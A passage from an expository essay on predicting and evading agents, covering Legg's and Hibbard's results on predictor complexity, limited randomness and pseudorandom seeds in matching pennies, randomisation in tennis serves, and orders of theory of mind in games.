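A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex. Legg counts a predictor as having learnt a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. The sequence that it always gets wrong must then have a complexity above *n*. That sequence is at most *c* bits more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's own complexity must be more than *n* − *c*.

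It needn't be much more complex than that, either. Legg shows how to build a predictor that learns every sequence up to *n* bits:

1. Let *h* be the number of programs of at most *n* bits that go on printing symbols forever. Store *h* in the predictor.
2. After seeing *k* symbols, run all programs of at most *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 symbols.
3. Find the first of these, in some fixed order, whose output matches the history, and guess the symbol it printed next.

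The predictor needs *h* because some programs stop printing but keep running, and no general method can identify them all. Without *h*, it could wait forever for one of them to print. The list of programs is finite, so a long enough history rules out all the wrong ones. Storing *h* takes about *n* + 2 log₂ *n* bits, or about 1,021 bits for *n* = 1,000. The rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

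The requirement applies only to a predictor that must learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity. A program that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million random symbols followed by endless zeros. A short program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that endlessly repeats the same million random symbols, though the sequence is far more complex than the program.

Nobody can specify these powerful predictors by mathematics alone, because nobody can calculate *h* in general. Legg also proved that any consistent system of mathematics has a level beyond which no one can prove that a particular predictor learns everything up to that level. If such proofs existed at every level, a short program could search all possible proofs for one at level *n* and print the predictor. The program would then be a short description of a predictor whose complexity must be about *n*,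 which is impossible once *n* is large. Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. An agent trying to exceed this limit would have to find out by experiment whether it had succeeded.

### Hibbard's hierarchy of evaders

*Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) turns this contest into a measure of intelligence. Hibbard disliked that the Legg-Hutter measure gives most of the credit for easy environments and counts the mistakes an agent makes while it is still learning. In his alternative, an agent plays matching pennies against evaders that can see and react to its past guesses. The agent passes against an evader if it always guesses correctly from some round onwards.

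One version of the measure ranks evaders by how many internal states they have. A machine's state is all the information it keeps between rounds, so a machine with one state stores nothing and can respond only to the last guess. Level *m* contains every evader with at most *m* states. An agent's score is the highest level at which it passes against every evader. If two agents have the same score, the one that stops making mistakes sooner ranks higher.

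There are four evaders with one state: one always shows 0, one always shows 1, one copies the predictor's last guess, and one reverses it. Hibbard's predictor starts with all four on a list. Each round, it guesses what the first evader left on the list would show, then removes every evader that would have shown something different from what its opponent actually showed. In the first round, both sides treat the previous guess as 0.

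| Evader | Symbols shown in rounds 1–6 | Predictor's guesses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Copy the last guess | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the last guess | 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 2 |

The last row takes longest. The predictor first guesses 0, because "always 0" heads the list. The evader shows 1, which rules out "always 0" and "copy". The predictor then follows "always 1", which is right in round 2 and wrong in round 3. Only "reverse" is left, so the predictor makes no more mistakes. Against "copy", the predictor never finds out which evader it is facing, but this doesn't matter, because "copy" and "always 0" both show 0 every time if the predictor always guesses 0.

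The method works for any number of states, but the list soon becomes enormous. A machine with *m* states has 2*m* possible situations, one for each combination of its current state and the last guess (0 or 1). In each situation it has 2*m* possible responses, since it shows one of two symbols and moves to one of *m* states. That makes (2*m*)^(2*m*) machines, although many of them behave identically.

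Hibbard's predictor may remove only one evader from its list after a mistake. It would do better to guess what the majority of the remaining evaders would show, because each mistake would then remove at least half of them.

| States | Evaders on the list | Most mistakes a majority vote can make |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 8 |
| 3 | 46,656 | 15 |
| 4 | 16,777,216 | 24 |
| 10 | about 10^26 | 86 |

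With ten states, the predictor would lose at most 86 coins before it won every round. But it would have to keep track of about 10²⁶ machines, so in this game it would run short of computing power rather than evidence.

Every agent with finitely many states has a finite score. Suppose a predictor has *s* states. An evader can keep a running copy of the predictor and always show the opposite of the copy's next guess. The evader needs its own last symbol to update the copy, and it can work out that symbol by reversing the guess it has just seen. It therefore needs only *s* states and one extra for the first round. The predictor never learns to predict this evader, so the predictor can't score above *s*. But there is no highest score, because a large enough elimination predictor can exceed any given score.

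### Scores beyond the whole numbers

Hibbard's other version ranks evaders by computing time. An evader may use more steps as the game goes on, and higher levels allow that number to grow faster. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) corrected a small error in how this version counts steps, and separated its main idea (judging a predictor by the computing time of the evaders it can beat) from Hibbard's particular list of time limits. Hibbard took those limits from programs in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. A predictor that keeps within such a limit has a finite score, but some more powerful predictors beat the evaders at every level and score infinity.

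No program can calculate the score for every predictor in this version, or even always tell which of two predictors scores higher. For any program, we can build a predictor that guesses 1 until the program stops and then switches to a much better method. This predictor scores higher than one that always guesses 1 only if the program stops, so a reliable way to compare scores would solve the halting problem. With finitely many states, however, anyone with enough time could calculate the scores by running the predictor against each evader until their behaviour started to repeat.

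Ordinary numbers can't measure all these growth rates either. Suppose one predictor beats every evader that uses about *n* steps in round *n*, a second beats those that use *n*², a third beats those that use *n*³, and so on, with each scoring at least one point more than the last. A predictor that beats evaders using *n*^*n* steps beats all of those too, so its score should be higher than every whole number. Alexander and Hibbard proved that no unbounded scale of ordinary numbers can rank every growth rate in this way. One of their alternatives uses ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1 and so on, and gives the growth rate *n*^*n* the score ω^ω. But for any scale of this kind, some predictors still exceed it.

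It is unclear what these scores mean for intelligence in general. Alexander and Hibbard suggest measuring a general AI by ordering it to play the game, but concede that it might be bad at this and brilliant at other things. They also admit that a one-point lead on Hibbard's original scale is little guide to how much harder the additional evaders are.

### Can two agents predict each other?

Two deterministic agents can't both fully predict each other in matching pennies. The predictor would always be right if it knew every symbol in advance, but an evader that knew every guess in advance could show the other symbol and make the predictor always wrong.

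The philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar argument in 1965 to claim that people are sometimes unpredictable in principle, even to someone with complete data and unlimited ability to calculate. A person who wants to avoid prediction could repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else. Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose the predictor runs the evader's program to learn its choice, and the evader runs the predictor's program to learn its guess. Each has to wait for the other to finish, so neither ever does. Scriven had assumed that both could have enough time, but giving either side enough may leave the other with too little. The side with more computing power can predict the other completely, which is about as large an advantage as the game allows.

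The same reasoning limits forecasts that reach the people or machines they describe. A box with a red and a green light could be wired to read a forecast of which light it will turn on and then turn on the other. Any forecast the box reads will be wrong, but a forecast hidden from it can be right.

People who react less sharply to a forecast are easier to predict. Suppose a festival announces that *f*% of a town will attend, and (90 − *f*/2)% then turn up because some people dislike crowds. A forecast of 60% comes true even though everybody has read it. But if everyone stays at home when the forecast is 50% or more and everyone comes when it is lower, no forecast can be right. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps.

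An agent that plans ahead has a related problem, because the future it forecasts includes its own actions, which depend on the forecast. It can't solve this by running a complete copy of itself, since the copy would have to run another copy, and so on without end. But an agent doesn't usually need to predict its next action, because it can choose it. A chess program compares the outcomes of its available moves and picks one. For later moves, it has to use a simpler model of itself to estimate how it will choose once it knows more, and that model will sometimes be wrong. Unlike an evader, the agent has no reason to contradict its own forecast, and it can make its future behaviour easier to predict by keeping to a rule. Self-reference therefore rules out a perfect forecast in general, but we can't infer from this how much worse an agent's plans will be.

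### Having the capacity to represent another agent

sbenthall (2014), in *prediction and capacity to represent*, a forum post, drew a more general lesson. To predict an agent, an observer must be able to represent the agent's internal structure. People can't represent one another in much detail, which keeps them unpredictable and, on this view, free. More powerful machines might be able to represent people as completely as present computers can represent worms.

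Commenters objected that prediction often doesn't require knowledge of internal structure. One knew that birds would migrate at certain times of year without knowing anything about their insides, and another could predict his car while hardly understanding the engine. A third replied that statistics are enough only for an observer who never interacts with the agent, because someone who intervenes has to know how the agent will respond. That applies to matching pennies, where the evader may react to each guess, but a rule linking guesses to responses would be enough, even if it didn't describe how the evader works inside.

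*more on predicting agents*, the post that compares agents by the degree of the polynomials they can use, accepts part of this criticism. It requires only observations and the capacity to model the agent accurately enough. It also acknowledges that an observer's computing speed could matter, as well as the range of models the observer can represent.

Degree is a poor measure of that capacity. Suppose an agent produces the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on, and an observer can fit only polynomials of degree two. The observer predicts 58 instead of 64 after seeing 1, 8 and 27, and 119 instead of 125 after seeing 8, 27 and 64. Both predictions are 6 too low. If the observer notices this and adds 6 each time, it will predict every later cube without representing a polynomial of degree three. One commenter on the earlier post suggested comparing the complexity of the agent with that of the smallest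 model that predicts it. Some agents may have no perfect model simpler than themselves, while others contain enough redundancy for a much smaller model to work. This comparison is closer to Legg's results, in which a simple predictor can master some very complex sequences but not every sequence up to the same complexity.

Even a perfect model of another agent may not help an observer act better. One commenter imagined Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict exactly what the other will do but thinks their own approach is better. Whoever is wrong could copy the better strategy but sees no reason to. This can't happen in matching pennies, because the rules make it obvious how to use a correct prediction.

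The posts also suggest that an agent would change its goals as it became more intelligent, partly to make itself harder to exploit. Commenters replied that the agent could change its behaviour by changing only its beliefs, and that changing its goals would usually make it worse at achieving its existing ones. Another exchange concerned bacteria, which evolve resistance in reaction to our drugs, without predicting anything. An evader can therefore keep a much more intelligent opponent busy without being intelligent itself, which weakens the idea that the contest must be between increasingly intelligent minds.

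### A game without an equilibrium

In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) analysed repeated matching pennies between players who each choose a program before the first round. A player may choose the program at random, with some programs more likely than others, but the chosen program then acts deterministically. Each player's payoff is the share of rounds they win in the long run.

If every program must always give an answer, the game has no equilibrium. Suppose the evader's lottery gives the first program on some list a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The first seven together have a probability of 99.2%. A predictor with these seven programs can start by assuming it faces the first, and move to the next whenever it makes a mistake. If the evader has drawn one of the seven, the predictor makes at most six mistakes and wins all the other rounds. By including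 more programs, the predictor can bring its chance of success arbitrarily close to 100%.

The evader can use the same method against any lottery the predictor chooses, by showing the opposite of what each suspected program would guess. Whoever knows the other's lottery can therefore win almost everything. Brand and Dowe compare this to a contest to name the highest number, where every choice loses to some other. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply because there are infinitely many programs to choose from.

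If programs are allowed to run forever without answering, the predictor can win all but finitely many rounds. Brand and Dowe treat a program that never answers as having shown 0. The predictor can then run through a list of all possible programs, moving to the next whenever one makes a mistake. If the evader's program never answers in some round, the predictor's copy of it doesn't either, so both count as 0 and the predictor wins. The evader can't reliably show the opposite of a program that never answers, because it would have to know that no answer was coming, which is the halting problem again.

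No real referee could score this version, because nobody can wait forever to confirm that a program will never answer. It matters here mainly because a change in the rules turns an endless contest into one the predictor always wins.

### More intelligence or more computing?

All these results allow a great deal of time for learning. A predictor that loses the first trillion rounds and wins all the rest counts as having learnt to predict its opponent, but in a real match it would run out of money long before it started winning. The evader that defeats a given predictor also needs a copy of the predictor's program. Poker players and generals don't usually have anything like that for their opponents, and they may change their own methods before anybody can work them out.

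Computing power also accounts for much of what one might credit to intelligence. Legg describes a short program that can learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute, which covers practically every sequence that anyone could produce. After *n* symbols, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each, and predicts the next symbol with the first one that reproduces the sequence so far. This takes about 4 trillion steps after 20 symbols. After 50 symbols it takes about 5 × 10^30, and a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need 160,000 years to finish. The program also wouldn't run an 800-bit program, about 100 characters of text, until it had seen 800 symbols.

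This program has no insight, but given unlimited time it would outperform every person at predicting such sequences. Hibbard accepts that available computing is an important part of what his measure captures, and thinks it useful to know whether an agent can succeed regardless of how much computing it uses. But this makes it harder to use the measure to find out whether cleverer agents keep gaining, because an agent may reach a higher level either by finding a better method or by running the same method on a bigger machine.

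A fairer test of intelligence would give both sides the same resources, and Hibbard mentions an online matching pennies tournament that limits what its programs may use. But under a fixed limit the contest has an end. If neither side may use a machine with more than *m* states, each has only finitely many machines to choose from, so von Neumann's theorem applies. Each player can choose its machine at random, with probabilities that guarantee it a certain share of the rounds against any opponent within the limit. The contest can go further only if someone builds a larger machine. Hibbard notes that, according to current physics, the universe contains only a finite amount of information, so machines can't keep growing forever. In practice, players are unlikely to reach the end even under a fixed limit, since ten states already allow about 10^26 machines on each side.

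## Can a weaker agent protect itself by acting at random?

The evaders in Hibbard's hierarchy are all deterministic, so a predictor that finds the right program can foresee every move. If an evader instead tosses a fair coin each round, no predictor, however intelligent, can do better than break even on average. Knowing the evader's strategy and its earlier tosses doesn't help, because each toss is fair and independent of the ones before.

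An evader that chooses by flipping a fair coin may still lose through bad luck. If it stakes one coin on each of 100 rounds, it has about a 3% chance of finishing at least 20 coins down, and the same chance of finishing at least 20 up. The predictor's skill has no effect on these odds, so a superintelligence would do no better against this evader than a child would.

### How much randomness does the evader need?

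The evader needs one toss, or random bit, for every round. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) proved that if the evader has fewer than *n*(1 − *g*) random bits for a match of *n* rounds, where *g* is between 0 and 1, a predictor with unlimited computing power can win at least *g* coins a round on average. In a match of 100 rounds against an evader with fewer than 40 bits, *g* is 0.6, so on average the predictor can guess right in at least 80 rounds and win at least 60 coins.

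The predictor has to know the evader's program, the rule that turns random bits into choices, but it doesn't need to know the bits themselves. It lists every possible sequence of bits, about 550 billion for 39 bits, and takes a majority vote, much as a predictor can against Hibbard's evaders by listing every machine. Each round, it guesses the choice that most of the remaining sequences would produce, then crosses off those that don't match the evader's actual choice.

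A match of four rounds against an evader with two random bits shows how this works. H stands for heads and T for tails.

| How the evader uses its two bits | Possible sequences | Predictor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first two symbols at random, then repeat them | HHHH, HTHT, THTH, TTTT | 2 coins |
| Show tails once, in a randomly chosen round | THHH, HTHH, HHTH, HHHT | 2.5 coins |

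Against the first evader, the predictor breaks even on average for two rounds and then can predict every later move. The second evader tries to spread its randomness over the whole match, but it does worse than the first because guessing heads gives the predictor an advantage from the first round.

The proof adds the coins the predictor wins to the bits of information it gains. If the remaining entries split evenly, the predictor expects to win nothing, but the result halves the list, so it gains one bit. If all the entries agree, it wins a coin and learns nothing. If three quarters agree, it expects to win half a coin and learn about 0.8 bits. Budinich and Fortnow show that the expected total is never less than one per round, so over 100 rounds it is at least 100. An evader with fewer than 40 random bits can reveal fewer than 40 bits of information, so the predictor's expected winnings must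 be more than 60 coins.

An evader doesn't always need unlimited randomness to protect itself in an endless match. Suppose each round matters 1% less to the players than the one before. By Budinich and Fortnow's formula, an evader with 688 random bits can use them in the first 688 rounds and play predictably after that. Even if it loses every later round, those losses together are worth less than a tenth of a coin, valued at the start of the match.

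### Stretching a short seed

The majority vote soon becomes impractical. An evader with 400 random bits has about 10^120 possible ways to play, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding what most of them would do next. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also considered players limited to polynomial time, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

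For such players, the answer depends on whether one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Multiplying two large primes may be an example, since factoring the product seems to be hard.

If one-way functions exist, the evader can use a pseudorandom generator. This is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time program can reliably tell apart from real coin tosses. One design described by Budinich and Fortnow works like this:

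1. Take a one-way function *f* that never gives the same output for two different inputs, and split the seed into two halves, *x* and *y*.
2. Apply *f* to *x*, then to the result, and so on, until there are *n* values.
3. Turn each value into a single bit by counting the positions where both it and *y* have a 1. The bit is 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. For example, 1011 and 0110 both have a 1 only in the third position, so the bit is 1.
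4. Show the bits in reverse order, starting with the one from the last value.

The reverse order protects the evader. Anyone who knew one of the values could easily calculate those that came after it in the second step, but the evader has already shown the bits from those values. To find the next bit, the predictor has to work backwards by inverting *f*. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that any efficient way to guess such bits correctly noticeably more than half the time would also give an efficient way to invert the function.

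A predictor that won noticeably more than it lost would have to guess correctly in some round with probability noticeably above one half. Anyone could use it to test whether a sequence came from the generator, because it would be right exactly half the time against real coin tosses. No polynomial-time test can distinguish a good generator's output from coin tosses in this way, so no polynomial-time predictor can win more than a negligible amount per round.

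The seed can be much shorter than the match. For example, the theorem allows a seed of about √*n* bits for a match of *n* rounds, which would be 1,000 bits for a million rounds. However, the guarantee applies only once a match is long enough, and the theorem doesn't give that length.

Budinich and Fortnow also proved the converse. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient program can predict any long sequence generated from a short seed noticeably more than half the time. At most one player can be ahead in a zero-sum game. The other could do better by switching to such a program, so the players are not in equilibrium. Near-equilibrium play with short seeds is therefore possible if and only if one-way functions exist.

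Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although modern cryptography relies on them. A superintelligence might find a fast way to invert the functions in use, which would let it predict the evader's sequence. This method wouldn't work against an evader who tossed a real coin every round.

The seed can be even shorter if the evader has more computing time than the predictor. Under a further assumption about hard problems, Budinich and Fortnow show that a few times log *n* bits are enough, where *n* is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, log₂ *n* is about 20, so a seed three times that long has 60 bits and about 10^18 possible values. A predictor with enough time could try them all. Very short seeds therefore protect an evader with more computing power than the predictor, which a weaker agent is unlikely to have.

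Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games*, extended these results from matching pennies to other two-player zero-sum games. In any such game where equilibrium play needs randomness, a player whose randomness falls short of the required amount by a fixed proportion loses a fixed amount per round to an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also considered efficient opponents, assuming one-way functions do not exist. Such an opponent plays its equilibrium strategy until it has worked out the seed from the other player's choices, then uses the seed to predict a later choice. Their proof guarantees only one profitable round, so the average gain may be tiny in a long match. How much an efficient opponent could win in total is an open question.

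### What random play can't protect

Random play secures only the value of the game, which may be poor. In tennis, the server chooses where to hit the ball, and the receiver has to guess before seeing where it goes. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) gives a made-up example that resembles its data from professional matches. The table shows how often the server wins the point.

| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
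|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

The receiver's equilibrium strategy is to guess left two thirds of the time. The server then wins 65% of points, whichever side they serve to. Tennis scoring magnifies this advantage, so a receiver who randomises perfectly still loses about 83% of the server's service games. Being unpredictable doesn't make up for weaker strokes or, in other contests, for having fewer soldiers or less money.

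The player must also choose with the right probabilities. If this receiver tossed a fair coin instead, the server could win 68.5% of points by always serving to the left. In matching pennies the right probabilities are obvious, but no-limit poker has so many decision points that even the best programs only approximate them. A weaker agent will often be worse at working them out, but it may be able to copy them. Even someone who understood very little about poker would be almost safe against any opponent in two-player limit hold'em if they could look up Cepheus's choices during the game.

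Acting at random can also interfere with an agent's goals. Suppose a convoy can take a fast road, which makes the trip worth 10, or a slow one, which makes it worth 4. An enemy can ambush one road, and a trip that meets the ambush is worth nothing. If the convoy always takes the fast road, the enemy will wait there. The convoy's equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, taking the fast road only two times in seven, which guarantees an average of about 2.9 a trip. Even with perfect randomising, the convoy loses more than two thirds of what the trip would be worth without an enemy. If both roads end at the same gate, the enemy can stop every trip by waiting there. Most plans have an unavoidable step like this, because an agent that wants a particular result has to do the things that bring it about.

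When both sides can profit, being predictable may be better. In one of Hubáček and colleagues' examples, two players earn 3 each in any round where both cooperate. A player who cheats earns 6 once, but the other then punishes the cheat by holding them to at most −3 in every remaining round. Both can therefore cooperate until the last round, when each tosses a coin to choose between two moves. That coin toss is the only randomness each player needs, however long the game lasts. In every earlier round, each knows what the other will do but can't profit from knowing it.

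Finally, an opponent that steals the seed of a pseudorandom generator and knows its program can predict every later choice. A badly chosen seed is almost as dangerous. If the evader uses the current time of day in seconds, there are only 86,400 possible seeds, and an opponent that follows the majority vote of the seeds still possible would make at most 16 mistakes before it won every round. A player who tosses real coins has no seed to steal, but can still reveal each result by accident. Tennis players look for small differences in how a server throws the ball up, and Pete Sampras was hard to read because he threw it to the same place wherever he was going to serve.

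### How well do people randomise?

People who try to act randomly usually change their choice too often. In 1987 Barry O'Neill had 25 pairs of people play 105 rounds of a card game, with a nickel for the winner of each round. The equilibrium strategy was to play the joker 40% of the time and each of three other cards 20% of the time, in no particular order. Walker and Wooders later tested the order in which each person played the joker and the other cards. The order was detectably different from random for 15 of the 50 people, although chance alone would produce only two or three such cases, and 13 of those 15 people had switched too often.

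Their opponents didn't always take advantage. One player won 83% of the rounds in which they played the joker and only 21% of the others, yet played the joker just a third of the time. Predictable habits are less dangerous against opponents who don't notice them, but a more intelligent opponent would probably have noticed this one.

Professional tennis players have had years of practice and have much more to gain. Walker and Wooders studied 3,026 first serves from ten matches between leading men, divided into 40 groups by server and by the side of the court he served from. If the receiver is playing an equilibrium strategy, serves to the left and to the right should win equally often. Overall, servers won 64% of points when they served to the left and 65% when they served to the right. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the 40 groups, and about two would be expected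 by chance. But the servers, like O'Neill's subjects, switched direction too often to be random.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the analysis with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. For men, serves in the two directions again won equally often. For women, this was true only against receivers in the top half of the rankings. They suggest that guessing badly hurts a receiver less in women's tennis because the serves are slower, so a player can succeed without correcting the mistake.

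Both men and women switched direction too often when serving. Among players who serve to each side equally often overall, men would follow a serve to the right with another to the right an estimated 42% of the time, and women 34%. Higher-ranked men's serves were closer to random.

Combining the men's figure with Walker and Wooders's made-up example gives a rough estimate of how much this habit hurts the server. A receiver who knew the habit exactly could modestly reduce the server's share of points won, from 65% to about 63%, and of service games won, from 83% to about 80%. In a single match, the receiver would also find it hard to distinguish such a weak pattern from chance.

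In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) dispute that the best players are close to equilibrium. They include serves at the receiver's body as well as to either side, and let the chance of winning depend on the score and the directions of the last two first serves. For most of the leading players they studied, some directions won more often than others. They estimate that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing the best direction every time.

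This estimate assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving the same way. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend the strategy, because it involves no randomness and a receiver would eventually learn it. They also calculated strategies that kept some randomness and allowed for errors in their estimates. These still improved the server's chances significantly, so the result doesn't depend entirely on a receiver who never adapts. But the gain of 20 percentage points is probably much more than Nadal could keep for long.

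They also question whether patterns in the serves are a mistake. A player may serve better to the place he has just served to, or the receiver may return better from there. A server who takes this into account will serve in patterns even if he is playing an equilibrium strategy.

Servers who switch direction too often could correct the habit by memorizing a list of random digits before a match. But they would still have to decide how often to serve in each direction. Anderson and colleagues attribute the lost games mainly to servers' wrong beliefs about their chances in each direction, which random digits can't correct.

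## Does reasoning more deeply about another mind keep paying?

A player who chooses at random is safe, but can't take advantage of an opponent's habits. That requires predicting the opponent, who may be trying to predict the player too. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Its order is the number of steps of "she thinks that I think" that an agent reasons through. An agent of order 0 predicts people only from their past behavior, without considering their minds. An agent of order 1 considers what others expect it to do, an agent of order 2 considers what others think it expects of them, and so on.

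Suppose two people are playing rock-paper-scissors, and both threw paper in the last round.

- A player of order 0 expects the opponent to throw paper again, and throws scissors.
- A player of order 1 expects the opponent to reason like that and throw scissors, so throws rock.
- A player of order 2 expects rock, and throws paper.
- A player of order 3 expects paper, and throws scissors.

If the loser pays the winner one coin, the player named on the left wins these amounts:

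| | Against order 0 | Against order 1 | Against order 2 | Against order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 0** | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Order 1** | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Order 2** | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Order 3** | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who uses theory of mind one order above the opponent's wins, but a player two orders above loses. Third-order reasoning leads back to the same throw as using no theory of mind. The best order is therefore one above the opponent's, and a player who can't tell the opponent's order has to choose based on which orders are common. If every opponent is of order 0 or 1, order 2 earns more than order 1 only when more than two thirds of opponents are of order 1.

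### Where the gains fade

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) measures how much each order helps over repeated play by simulating agents that learn about their opponents. An agent of order 2, for example, makes separate predictions at orders 0, 1 and 2. It becomes more confident in a higher order when that order's prediction is correct and a lower order's would have been wrong, and less confident when the higher order's prediction is wrong.

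In one of their examples, an agent's record of past rounds suggests a 50% chance that its opponent will throw rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. On that evidence alone, the agent should throw paper. But when it puts itself in the opponent's place, it concludes that she will throw paper. It has 90% confidence in this kind of reasoning, so it raises the chance that she throws paper to 93% and throws scissors instead.

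The agents played four zero-sum games. The first was ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and the next two were versions with five options, one in which each option beats one other and one in which each beats two. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, both players have tokens numbered 1 to 5. Each round they play one token at the same time, and the higher number wins. Each token can be used only once. In all four games, a player can break even on average by choosing at random.

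| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 against order 0 | Order 1 wins on average unless it learns very slowly, and wins almost every round if both learn fast | Order 1 wins on average unless it learns very slowly |
| Order 2 against order 1 | Order 2 has a slightly smaller advantage | Order 2 wins, but its average score is 0.13 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Order 3 against order 2 | Order 3 has a small advantage and sometimes loses | Order 3 scores above 0.1 only if its opponent doesn't learn at all |
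| Order 4 against order 3 | The faster learner wins | The two usually draw |

Order 3 also gained little in the five-option game where each option beats one other, so having only three throws to choose from doesn't explain why the gains fade. De Weerd and colleagues attribute the fading to changes in how the opponent plays. When an agent of order 2 faces one of order 3, both start by playing as if they were of order 0. Each notices that order 1 predicts the other well and begins to use it, and then the same happens with order 2. The agent of order 2 can no longer predict its opponent, because that would take order 3. All its predictions fail, so it loses confidence in them and drifts back towards order 0. When the agent of order 3 tries to exploit this, the other recognizes what it is doing and changes again. This repeated switching makes the weaker agent hard to predict, even though it isn't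 trying to be.

Agents that could reason several orders deeper than their opponents did about as well as agents that could reason one order deeper, because they could fall back on whichever order was working. So if an agent checks its predictions, being able to reason more than one order deeper than its opponent stops helping but need not hurt.

These results come from one design, in which every agent chooses whatever looks best and never randomises on purpose. A cleverer agent of order 3 might learn to anticipate the other agent's confusion. But an agent of order 1 already wins almost every round against a fast learner of order 0, so further reasoning could add little. The opponent's exploitability limits the gain, as it does in poker. Theory of mind also wasn't always the best use of an agent's memory. In rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to benefit more from remembering more of the opponent's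 past moves, while in Limited Bidding theory of mind helped in ways that a longer memory did not.

The gains from deeper reasoning also fade when both agents can benefit. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found that first-order agents made better trades than zero-order agents, and second-order agents did better still by taking rival offers into account, but higher orders brought diminishing returns.

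### How many steps people take

In an example from de Weerd and colleagues, Alice is planning a surprise party for Bob and hasn't realized that he has found out. Understanding this requires reasoning about what Alice thinks Bob knows (order 2). People can do this, but they don't necessarily reason this far when they play a game.

In a well-known experiment, each person guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists sort players of such games into types. Type 0 chooses at random, which gives an average of 50. Type 1 expects everyone else to choose at random and guesses 33, type 2 expects everyone else to guess 33 and guesses 22, and type 3 guesses 15. Someone who reasoned this way forever would guess 0, which is the equilibrium. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 results, the average first guess was about 37, so the target was about 24, and a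 guess of 22 would have been much closer than a guess of 0. In 2005 more than 19,000 readers of the Danish newspaper *Politiken* entered a similar contest, and the target was 21.6.

A type 1 player doesn't consider what anyone else is thinking, so type 1 corresponds roughly to order 0, and type 2 to order 1. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) reports that studies usually put most people at type 1 or 2 and find that type 3 and above is very rare. Mohlin adds that people who play a game many times often reach the equilibrium. He also cites Ohtsubo and Rapoport's objection that people may reason further than their choices suggest but have trouble calculating the best reply. In Ohtsubo and Rapoport's experiment, the most common depth was four steps.

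The estimates depend on what researchers assume about type 0. In hide-and-seek experiments, one person hides an object in one of four boxes and another has to find it. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri explained people's choices by assuming that type 0 prefers boxes that stand out, and that higher types respond to that preference. Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure which boxes actually stand out to people. The explanation failed when any of these measurements replaced the assumed preferences. A modified version fitted the hide-and-seek data well, but neither version explained what people did in a related game. We therefore can't infer how deeply a person reasons directly from their choices.

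### Being right without being smart

If reasoning more deeply about other minds always gave an advantage, we might expect evolution to have made people better at it. Economists have studied this with models in which players pass on their way of reasoning to their descendants, and those who earn more have more descendants.

*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991; journal version 1993) models "dumb" players, who each always use one strategy, and levels of "smart" players, who know what everyone at lower levels will do and choose accordingly. Stahl asked whether the smarter players would take over, and found that they didn't. If they had, it would have helped justify game theory's usual assumption that all players are extremely intelligent.

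The traveller's dilemma, a game that Mohlin uses, shows why. An airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays both owners that amount. Otherwise it pays both the lower claim, plus $2 for the owner who made it and minus $2 for the other. The best response to a claim of $100 is to claim $99 and receive $101. But the other owner can see this too and claim $98. Repeating this reasoning eventually rules out every claim except $2.

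Stahl proved that when this kind of reasoning leaves only one strategy, dumb players who happen to use it survive alongside the smart players, who never dominate. Dumb players who use any other strategy die out. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, someone born to claim $2 ends up earning as much as the most sophisticated reasoner.

Mohlin's model uses the types from the guessing experiments, and lets each type believe that everybody else is of a lower type. The result depends on the game:

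- In a game where both players want to make the same choice, every type above 0 chooses the same thing and earns the same amount.
- In a game such as Hawk-Dove, where it pays to be aggressive against a peaceful opponent and peaceful against an aggressive one, several types survive together. If everyone were of one type and behaved alike, a few players of another type could do better by behaving differently.
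- In the traveller's dilemma, the highest types take over, because they undercut everyone else.

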